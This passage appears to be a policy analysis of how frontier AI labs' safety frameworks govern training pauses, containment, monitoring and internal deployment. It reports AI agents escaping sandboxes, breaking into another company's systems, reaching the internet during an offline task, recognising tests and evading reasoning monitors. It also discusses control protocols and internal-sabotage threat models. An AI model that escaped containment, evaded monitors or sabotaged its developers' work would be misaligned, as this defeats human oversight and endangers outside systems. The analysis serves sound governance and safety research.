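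Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore stopped treating self-replication alone as a reason to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI thought that how replication could cause severe harm was not yet understood well enough, and planned to make it a full category if a model showed the ability. This was a reasonable response to weak evidence in 2024 and 2025. But a model that can copy itself out of a company's systems is dangerous before release, so replication is one of the abilities for which a development threshold is most useful.

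### Google DeepMind's security condition

Google DeepMind's framework has distinguished security measures from deployment measures since its first version, in May 2024. Under that version, if a model reached an alert threshold before the right measures were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. The aim was to prevent a model from reaching a Critical Capability Level without the matching security.

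In February 2025 Google DeepMind softened this wording. Under the new version, a response plan might include a hold on development if readily available measures were not enough. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the accompanying rule that response plans went for approval to corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Those bodies could approve a plan that let training continue.

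Version 3.1, from April 2026, is firmer because it makes adequate security a condition for further development. But the condition mainly addresses theft of the weights, and the company itself judges whether its security is adequate.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training call for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The duty depends on the kind of work the developer is doing, so nobody first has to establish that the model has reached a capability threshold. This avoids much of the argument over ambiguous tests.

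This use extends the usual idea of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or to deploy, and it counts training as part of development. Unlike an argument for deployment, which concerns a finished model, an argument for training has to cover every version of the model that the run will produce, most of which do not exist when the run begins.

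Such an argument has to rely heavily on things that staff can check in advance, such as the sandbox and the monitoring. OpenAI's 2025 framework already has suitable building blocks, although the company wrote them to show that safeguards at the High threshold were good enough. OpenAI lists five claims that could show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm:

- The model lacks the ability to act autonomously in the relevant way.
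- It applies human values consistently in new situations.
- It understands and follows instructions that rule out harm.
- People and other AI systems reliably detect and stop harmful actions.
- The system around it gives it no means of carrying out the harm.

OpenAI also suggests tests for these claims. Testers can train a model to be hostile and measure how often the monitors catch it. To check the sandbox, they can run "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to break out of a weaker copy of the real controls. If a checkpoint escapes the copy, the developer has a warning before the real sandbox fails. In a training safety case, staff could repeat these tests at agreed points and stop the run if a claim no longer held.

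How much the safety case relies on each claim would have to change as the model improved. Early in a training run, a developer could argue mainly that the model was too limited to do serious damage. Anthropic likewise says in its recommendations on sabotage that a simple case based on limited ability may be enough at first, but that monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour matter more later. At its threshold for automated research, Anthropic adds that AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment. Developers should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. A safety case written partly by closely related models would need independent checks.

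OpenAI has started to build this requirement into its research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported in November that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. The Chinese news site ITHome reported that the process calls for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that OpenAI accepts slower releases as a result. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had told reporters in August that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

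These rules go further than the 2025 framework, which has no general requirement of this kind below Critical. OpenAI plans to rewrite that framework and is moving alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Until the new version appears, outsiders have to piece together OpenAI's conditions for training from the framework, several posts and press briefings.

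### Three designs

The frameworks contain three designs for deciding when training may continue. One design has two thresholds, where the lower restricts release and the higher also restricts training. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are the clearest example. This design lets a company continue research on a model that is too dangerous to release. But the company has to notice when a model passes from the lower level to the higher, possibly in the middle of a training run, when tests are least reliable. A model may also be worth stealing long before it reaches the higher level, which is why OpenAI had to add security controls at High.

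Google DeepMind, and Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, attached two sets of safeguards to one threshold. The developer needs the security safeguards to continue training and the misuse safeguards to release the model. A regulator could divide an approval in the same way. Inspectors could check security before training began, since this doesn't require a finished model, and examine the misuse safeguards once the developer had decided who would get access. This design provides less protection against a model that acts dangerously during training, unless the rules add containment and monitoring to the security safeguards.

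Anthropic's 2026 policy and OpenAI's training guidelines call for an argument instead of a fixed list. This lets a developer use new safeguards without waiting for someone to amend the rules, and combine several imperfect ones. But there is no obvious standard for when an argument fails. Two competent reviewers may disagree, and a developer that reviews its own argument has a strong incentive to find it convincing. This approach therefore depends much more than a fixed list does on who has the power to reject the argument. Under OpenAI's guidelines, at least, a training run cannot continue without the argument. Anthropic recommends an argument to the industry but, outside the situations involving competitors, does not require one before continuing its own training.

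### A model that reaches the first biological threshold

Suppose a company is halfway through a reinforcement learning run. Tests on a checkpoint show that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training create a known biological weapon. The company accepts the result. It has not finished upgrading its security, has no reliable filters against misuse, and wants to train for another two months. The table shows what would follow under each set of rules. Google DeepMind defines its threshold somewhat differently, so the example assumes the model has reached that threshold too.

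| Rules | Can training continue? | What has to be ready before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | No, until the company has the ASL-3 safeguards needed for training | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | No, until the company meets the Security Standard or approves equivalent interim measures | The Deployment Standard |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, unless the company chooses to pause or a commitment related to competitors applies | No fixed condition; the company plans to maintain ASL-3 protections |
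| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, but the company should already have hardened its security | Safeguards that bring the score down to medium |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, but the company must have High security controls; no explicit halt if they are late | High safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Only with safety documentation for the run, whatever the biological tests show | The 2025 rule still applies |
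| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Only with adequate security | Safeguards against misuse and an approved safety case |

The seven rules differ this much only because the safeguards are late. With good security and a sound safety case for the run, the company could continue under all seven. Anthropic has had ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, so even its old pause rule would probably not stop a new model at this threshold today, provided those safeguards covered it.

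If training continued and the model became able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI's 2025 framework would require it to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard and had sufficient safeguards in place. Google DeepMind has no second critical level for biological weapons, so the same security condition would still apply, although a new assessment might lead the company to ask for more security. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3 if the model could also substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Those safeguards did not exist, so Anthropic's commitment not to train without adequate ones would have pointed to a pause.

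Under its current policy, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share its findings with policymakers. It recommends that the industry go further and make theft or misuse difficult even for well-funded teams, probably with security close to RAND's level 4. But it does not promise to pause training until it reaches that level itself. OpenAI's 2025 rules are more permissive about training than Google DeepMind's at the lower biological threshold. At the higher threshold, OpenAI is the only one of the three companies whose current framework explicitly requires it to stop.

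## When training was stopped or delayed

OpenAI first had to apply its rule for the Critical threshold in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It had already stopped some of its research because of an incident. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic held back training several more times, often for reasons their frameworks did not cover.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

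During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately paused frontier model inference (running a model to produce output) for any research that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Such a pause also delays reinforcement learning with tools, because the model cannot attempt its training tasks. The company restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed more changes first.

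OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. It announced this pause on August 18 without giving the exact dates. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

The most obvious gap was in monitoring. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and left out some other training and evaluation with tools. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that nobody was monitoring the model in the July incident because the company had underestimated what it could do.

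OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more thorough and expensive automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

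### Astra and the largest training run

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of August 6 and published it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights. Work that met them could continue.

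By August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements, but staff still had to move a significant number of jobs to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which in practice gave it some of the priority it had under the 2023 framework.

If Astra had definitely reached Critical, then on a strict reading of the rule OpenAI would have had to halt all further development until it had specified a Critical standard of safeguards. OpenAI could defend a partial pause because it had not yet concluded that Astra was at that level. Because its finding was precautionary, OpenAI could act early, but it could also decide how much to stop.

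OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Meanwhile it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on August 28, once it had put its new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

The large run, meant for future versions of Astra, had been going for four days when OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was at Critical and published its safeguards. OpenAI may well have settled the safeguards internally before the restart, but outsiders could not compare them with the run beforehand. OpenAI also did not announce a threshold that the evidence of alignment had to meet.

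### The pause after September 20

On September 20 an agent in a training task that was supposed to run offline gained limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. The automatic stop failed, and OpenAI staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. In August OpenAI had allowed half an hour for the most serious alerts.

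OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The monitoring seems to have worked, since staff received an alert, but detection was of limited use while the run continued.

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more red-teaming. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company would not resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

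Training resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and ITHome both report an 11-day pause. That count appears to start on September 20, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run. Much of the other work therefore probably stopped for less time.

To meet the second condition, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in OpenAI's own services, which allowed them to leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It also concluded that agents had no trivially easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, but a few days of testing probably could not support a much stronger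 conclusion.

OpenAI disclosed only on October 23, 22 days later, that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

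OpenAI now believes that frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction. Raj explains that if Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests to the models. This addresses the faulty stop in September, but the 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system has decided to intervene.

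### Anthropic's pause and delay

In mid-August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. It cited its 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. An environment is a set of tasks and tools on which a model trains, so Anthropic could pause the riskier ones without stopping all training. The statements are compatible, but the first gave a poor idea of how cautious Anthropic was being with some of its training.

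The most likely trigger was a series of incidents in which Anthropic's models accessed the systems of real organisations during evaluations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic had revealed these incidents. The company's countermeasures also fit this explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built a system to block apparent attempts to escape a test environment, end the task and alert a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

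Anthropic's second decision was to delay pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on November 30. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay will continue if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

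To guard against theft, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research onto similarly secure systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is replacing outside software with its own and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. For alignment, it is improving its pre-training data and reinforcement learning environments. Before it includes a significant new algorithm in training, it assesses whether the algorithm would make models less safe or harder to monitor. It also plans to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to help with research on their successors.

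Twenty days before this announcement, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That finding may have influenced Amodei, but under Anthropic's policy, meeting that threshold is not a reason to delay training, so the delay is best understood as management's judgement.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a comparable pause or delay in training for safety reasons in 2026. It may have held back runs without saying so, or found its safeguards adequate each time. No public case shows how the company applies its security condition for further development when the required security is not ready in time.

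### What made the companies stop

The table compares the main trigger for each decision with the company's written rules at the time.

| Pause or delay | Main trigger | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research with code or internet tools, from July | Incident | No explicit halt below Critical |
| OpenAI: Astra work without the stricter security controls, from August 7 | Written development threshold, applied as a precaution | Yes, if Astra counted as Critical |
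| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, two weeks | Incident; the finding on Astra added urgency | Possibly for Astra, but not for less capable models |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run, until August 28 | Management's judgement, after the incident and the finding on Astra | Probably, since the run was for future versions of Astra |
| OpenAI: training and tool use for its most capable models, after September 20 until October 1 | Incident | Arguably for models at Critical, because a safeguard had failed |
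| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, several weeks in summer | Probably incidents | No |
| Anthropic: pre-training of the next model, from November to January | Management's judgement | No |

Only the August pause of Astra work began mainly because of a written threshold. OpenAI's development rule for Critical models gave staff a recognised reason to slow a valuable model on preliminary evidence. But a threshold describes what a model can do, and most of the other decisions followed evidence that the company could not contain its models as well as it had thought.

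The largest run is harder to classify. OpenAI attributed its slower pace to a combination of the incident, the evidence on Astra and rapid progress in its research. It then held this run back longer than the others while it set higher standards for the training environment. The framework may have required some delay, but management decided what those standards were and when the company had met them.

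### What the pauses cost

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored, although the figure varies a lot between jobs. The increase for a whole training run would be smaller, because a run also uses computation to update the model's weights. If inference made up 60% of a run's computation, for example, monitoring all of it would add about 12% to the total. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, but eWeek expects that the extra cost will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models and that customers will wait longer for new releases.

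OpenAI has not said how much the pauses themselves cost, but has acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic has reassigned staff as well as losing time. It moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, and is now moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over the closest competitor. Anthropic's shares nonetheless rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company was listed on the stock market. It is impossible to tell from one day's trading how the shares would have moved without the delay, but the rise suggests that a pause need not frighten shareholders.

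### What a regulator would have needed to know

To find the danger before the July incident, an inspector would have needed a list of the research jobs that gave models tools, with the networks each job could reach and the monitoring that covered it. Capability scores would not have shown where the danger was. OpenAI could have provided the list before the evaluation started. From it, the inspector might have learned that a capable model was about to work without monitoring, even if everyone underestimated how capable the model was.

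On August 7 the regulator would have needed to know which Astra jobs were continuing and whether each met the new controls. OpenAI told the public about its finding within a day, so it could have told a regulator as quickly. But a regulator would need access to the company's systems to check that the right jobs had stopped, especially in a partial pause, when some training continues and an inspector cannot just look for idle computers.

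The next important date was August 28. Before the largest run restarted, a regulator would have wanted to see the new requirements, the evidence that OpenAI had met them and the results of the smaller runs. OpenAI had developed at least one relevant test, based on the July incident, to check whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

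This result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulated environment and one kind of task. OpenAI published it as evidence for releasing Astra, whereas the large run would produce new versions that nobody had tested. About three weeks later, a research model in training went beyond its limits in a different kind of task. A regulator would therefore have needed fresh results from checkpoints during the run.

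After the September incident, the most urgent question was whether other training runs depended on the same faulty network restriction. OpenAI apparently suspected they might, since it extended the pause to them. A regulator would have needed notice within hours to ask this question in time to be useful. Before October 1, it would also have needed someone independent to test the repairs, or at least to examine OpenAI's results. Disclosure three weeks after training resumed could help outsiders learn from the incident but came too late to influence the decision to restart.

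Anthropic's delay gives a regulator more time, because training has not begun. Anthropic has not said what would satisfy Amodei in January. It has described the work it is doing, and some of it is easy to check, such as whether it has moved more of its research onto secure systems. Progress on alignment is harder to judge, and the company has announced no result that the next model's training plan must achieve. If Anthropic and an outside reviewer agreed before January on what evidence would be enough, it would be much easier to tell afterwards whether the delay had worked.

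### Restraint, or thresholds that act too late

One view is that these pauses show voluntary restraint working. OpenAI slowed a valuable model before it was sure the model was dangerous, and Anthropic delayed another though there had been no incident. Both companies went further than their frameworks clearly required. The pauses were also useful, because OpenAI's agents found real routes out of its research environments before training resumed in October. Fortune reported that some safety experts welcomed the new controls and pauses but wanted more.

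This view is persuasive about the companies' willingness to stop, but less so about prevention, because in most cases they stopped after a model had already gone outside its limits. They also chose the length of each pause and judged for themselves whether they had fixed the problem. A company under more financial pressure might have made the same announcements and resumed sooner. Amodei himself does not think voluntary commitments are enough, because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. Pachocki has called for ways to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries.

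The opposing view is that the written thresholds took effect too late. Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, was not involved in the July incident. The model involved therefore had no Critical designation, and the framework's explicit halt did not apply to it. Yet it was capable enough to help break into another company's systems. By the time OpenAI applied the halt to Astra, the kind of harm that a development threshold should prevent had already happened, though on a much smaller scale than the framework's definition of severe harm requires.

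OpenAI's testing adds to this criticism. The company believes the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the incident. If so, it already knew how to stop this behaviour but had not applied those safeguards to the research environment. A framework that concentrates safeguards on release can leave a model with weaker safeguards in the laboratory than after release.

OpenAI's Critical threshold was not protecting the research environment at the time of the July incident. Defenders of the thresholds could fairly defend the definition by saying that OpenAI never meant the Critical level to prevent every break-in, and that ordinary security should have dealt with this one. But a lower threshold, with mandatory monitoring and containment during development, might well have prevented the incident.

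It is less clear that a lower threshold would have prevented the September incident. OpenAI had already tightened its rules and had a safety case for the training run, but one assumption in that case was false. Trying to break the containment before the run would have been more useful than assessing the model's abilities again. For research in which models use tools, this favours checking containment from the start over waiting until the model crosses a capability threshold.

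Anthropic's delay could become better evidence for voluntary restraint, since it began before training and without an incident. As of early December 2026, though, the company has only postponed the run. Holding back will be harder in January if the safety work is late and a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

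## Internal use between training and release

A company can use a finished model internally for months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic, for example, held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of the company. If developers needed a regulator's approval only for training and release, they would not need any outside approval for what a model did in between.

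### What a two-stage rule misses

Between training and release, the developer's staff may ask the model to write software, run experiments and search the company's defences for flaws. Testers can often keep a model in a sealed environment, but a model doing real work needs access to real systems. ITHome reports that OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messaging system, code and infrastructure.

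A misaligned model with this access could do lasting damage that nobody noticed at the time. It could leave a flaw in security software that later let someone, or the model itself, copy the weights. As a research assistant, it could make a safety experiment look more successful than it was. If it wrote or graded the next model's training tasks, it could reward behaviour the developer did not want. Releasing that next model might then expose the public to the problem, even though the first model never left the company.

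Protecting the weights from theft does little to reduce the risks of internal use. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it explained that the danger at its threshold for automated research generally came from "autonomous internal sabotage" and did not depend on theft.

A company that promises to test models "before deployment" may mean only before release, so the promise may not cover internal use. In its survey for *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute therefore asked developers whether outside testers had finished before or after broad internal deployment. It also asked what testing they required before such use, and one possible answer was that they had no formal requirements.

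### Google DeepMind's review of high-risk uses

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework extended the company's review from releases to some large-scale internal deployments. Version 3.1 requires review of "high-risk" internal deployments, which it defines as uses that could enable a severe threat scenario, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Purpose is probably a better test than size, because a small team could put a model in charge of a critical security system. But it leaves more to the company's judgement, since it is easier to count users than to decide which uses are dangerous.

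The review applies once a model has reached either threshold for automated research, or the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. The steps are much the same as before a release, so high-risk use can begin only after the governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. A model at either research threshold also needs a safety case. The safeguards may include limits on what the model can access.

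Google DeepMind does not require this review for its misuse thresholds, because it considers its ordinary controls on staff sufficient. Employees may therefore use a model before its misuse safeguards are ready, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The timing of the tests is a weakness. Google DeepMind promises a full capability assessment before a new model's first release, but not before its first internal use. Its checks after post-training runs may catch a large gain in capability earlier, but staff could still put a model to high-risk use before the company had formally established which thresholds it had reached.

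A model reaches the threshold for accelerating research only after the company has used the model to speed up AI progress substantially. A review triggered by this threshold can therefore restrict later use, but it cannot come before the work that took the model over the threshold. The lower threshold for stealth makes this problem less serious, because a model capable of transforming research would probably have reached it already and needed a review then.

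### What Anthropic must publish, and when

Anthropic's rules are mostly about disclosure. A regular Risk Report must cover an unreleased model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model the company deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". As with Google DeepMind's review, risks from biological and chemical weapons do not count towards this test, but they do count when Anthropic decides whether a newly released model needs an analysis.

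Between reports, the 30-day rule similarly compares internal models with every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, so small increases that Anthropic has not published also count.

However, the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. If staff started using a model on March 1 and Anthropic made the determination on April 10, the analysis would be due on May 10, after the model had been in use for 70 days.

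If Anthropic deployed such a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must also explain how the company made that decision and whether it still appears reasonable in light of new information. Reports come out every three to six months, and each covers the company's position on a date up to 30 days before publication. The public could therefore wait about seven months for an account of a decision made just after the date a report covers.

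The duties of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but the policy does not list conditions that a model must meet before internal use. It includes a plan to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. An outside reviewer could use those logs to reconstruct what an internal model had done, but only afterwards.

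### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. But its training guidelines a month later covered only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and so left out internal use.

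In its November post, OpenAI made internal deployment a separate stage, which a model can enter only after a safety review. Once employees need the model for practical work, the company can rely less on sandboxes, so alignment, controls in the surrounding systems and real-time monitoring become more important. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. ITHome reports that the company concentrates on preventing models from evading security restrictions, leaking data or sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

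OpenAI therefore decides whether to trust a model with less containment at the review before internal deployment. That decision may be getting harder. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card for two models it released in November. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi concludes that this kind of monitoring has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will, but accepts that monitors which also see the model's actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

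The system card also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model OpenAI has released at its High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier and was already helping with research. A rule that applied only at release would not require anyone to check for such a model.

OpenAI's three stages cover more uses than Google DeepMind's review, because OpenAI requires a safety review of every model before internal deployment, whichever thresholds the model has reached. But this safety review is not yet part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI writes that the review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group may not see them all. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also oversee the determinations.

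### Fourteen days before work on a successor

On November 30, Anthropic adopted a waiting period for new models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the period, and that he thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

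The better the new model is, the more research time the company loses by waiting. If the new model would make this research *s* times as fast as the old model does, work that takes 14 days with the old model would have taken 14/*s* days with the new one, so each wait loses the company 14 − 14/*s* days. That is a little over two days if the new model speeds up research by 20%, and seven days if it doubles the speed. The rule therefore delays research only slightly while progress is gradual, and delays it more when a new model greatly accelerates research, which is when slowing down is most useful.

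Anthropic's 14-day wait still limits the pace of development only loosely. If every model had to help build the next, the wait would allow up to 26 generations a year if training took no time. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law would allow between four and six. Anthropic's rule also doesn't require a model to pass any test before it starts work on its successor on day 15. The company decides when training has ended and which models advance the frontier.

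There is a good reason to exempt safety work, since researchers who had to study alignment with older models while waiting would lose some of the benefit of having a stronger one. But security work can give a model access to the systems that protect the weights, and Google DeepMind lists building security infrastructure as an example of high-risk internal use. The table compares the two companies' rules for a newly trained, unreleased model that advances the frontier and has reached the relevant thresholds.

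| Internal use | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the company's security systems | Only after review | No waiting period |
| Automating research on a more capable successor | Only after review | After 14 days |
| Research on alignment | Only after review if the company considers the use high-risk | No waiting period |
| Answering employees' questions about biology | No review of misuse safeguards | No waiting period |

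The rules in the first row differ because they address different dangers. Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow the cycle in which models improve their successors, while Google DeepMind's rule is meant to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. Anthropic's rule would not delay a new model inclined to weaken the company's defences.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work, and that outsiders cannot see whether it follows the rule. The distinction is hard to draw because a model that fixes a fault in training software, for example, may make the next model both safer and more capable. The commentary also compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent. Its author has seen an agent ignore such instructions, and argues that only restrictions built into the software are dependable.

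Anthropic could partly address this criticism by blocking the new model on capabilities teams' systems and recording a reason for each exempt use. An outside evaluator could then check a sample of the records. This would show whether the exemption was being used routinely, though it would not settle every borderline case.

### The cost to research

Internal review takes time, and developers want to use their best model as soon as possible. Some of the work they would use it for is valuable for safety. For example, if a model could find a serious security flaw today, a month-long review would leave the flaw open for another month. Reviews would also add up if every new version needed one.

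These drawbacks are a good reason to review uses according to their risk. While staff gather evidence about a new model, they can give it limited access and keep using the older one. A reviewer could approve a type of work for several similar versions, then review it again if a model gains important new abilities or wider access. Anthropic already appears to widen access in steps, since CNA reports that the company delayed the "full internal deployment" of one frontier model.

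Skipping the review can also cause delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to stop research already under way and rebuild some of its controls. If a review finds a problem before employees depend on a model, the company can fix it with less disruption.

### Where testing ends and use begins

A rule for internal deployment needs a starting point, and companies learn about a model partly by using it. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI accepts that it cannot put a model in every situation it might encounter, so it supplements fixed tests with observations from training and deployment.

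In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, which had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still helpful for comparing models. But a regulator could not get complete evidence before internal use begins, because some of that evidence comes only from use.

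A regulator could distinguish testing from internal use by asking what a model can access and whether the company relies on its work. Staff are testing a checkpoint if they give it a copy of some faulty code and discard its fix, but they are using it if they add the fix to the software that trains the next model, even if they also record the result as an evaluation.

Tests with real access would need safeguards too. The July incident happened during an evaluation, so a company should not be able to avoid safeguards by calling the work a test. OpenAI's requirement to monitor tool use in both research and internal deployment helps because staff do not have to decide which stage they are in before turning on the monitors.

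### Disclosure and permission

The most serious objection to Anthropic's reporting rules is that they do not make internal use conditional on anything. Anthropic could publish an honest and alarming analysis on the thirtieth day, fully satisfying its duty to publish, and keep using the model internally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds risk reports valuable when companies follow the spirit of the exercise, but thinks any company could meet the formal requirements with a report that revealed little.

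Anthropic can reply that disclosure affects decisions before publication. Managers who know they will have to defend a deployment may be more careful about approving it. At least 200 employees must receive each final Risk Report without redactions, and they can raise concerns if the public version is misleading. These pressures are real but depend on the company caring about its reputation and on employees speaking up.

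Outside evaluators who work inside a company could learn of problems sooner. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that it would work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. According to details quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. One claim it will examine is that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

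This is much better than relying on the company's own account, but the assessors have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the internal Slack. OpenAI's models can have access to Slack during internal deployment, so assessors may be unable to see some of the places where a model works. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

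Apollo's task is to assess and publish, so even with better access it would not decide whether internal use could begin. Mathur reports that Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block internal deployment when the risk is unacceptable. A waiting period could give regulators time to use that power. The developer would notify the regulator when training ended and describe the first high-risk uses it planned, including security work. Those uses could begin at the end of the period unless the regulator objected or asked for more evidence.

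## The conditions for release and how they were applied

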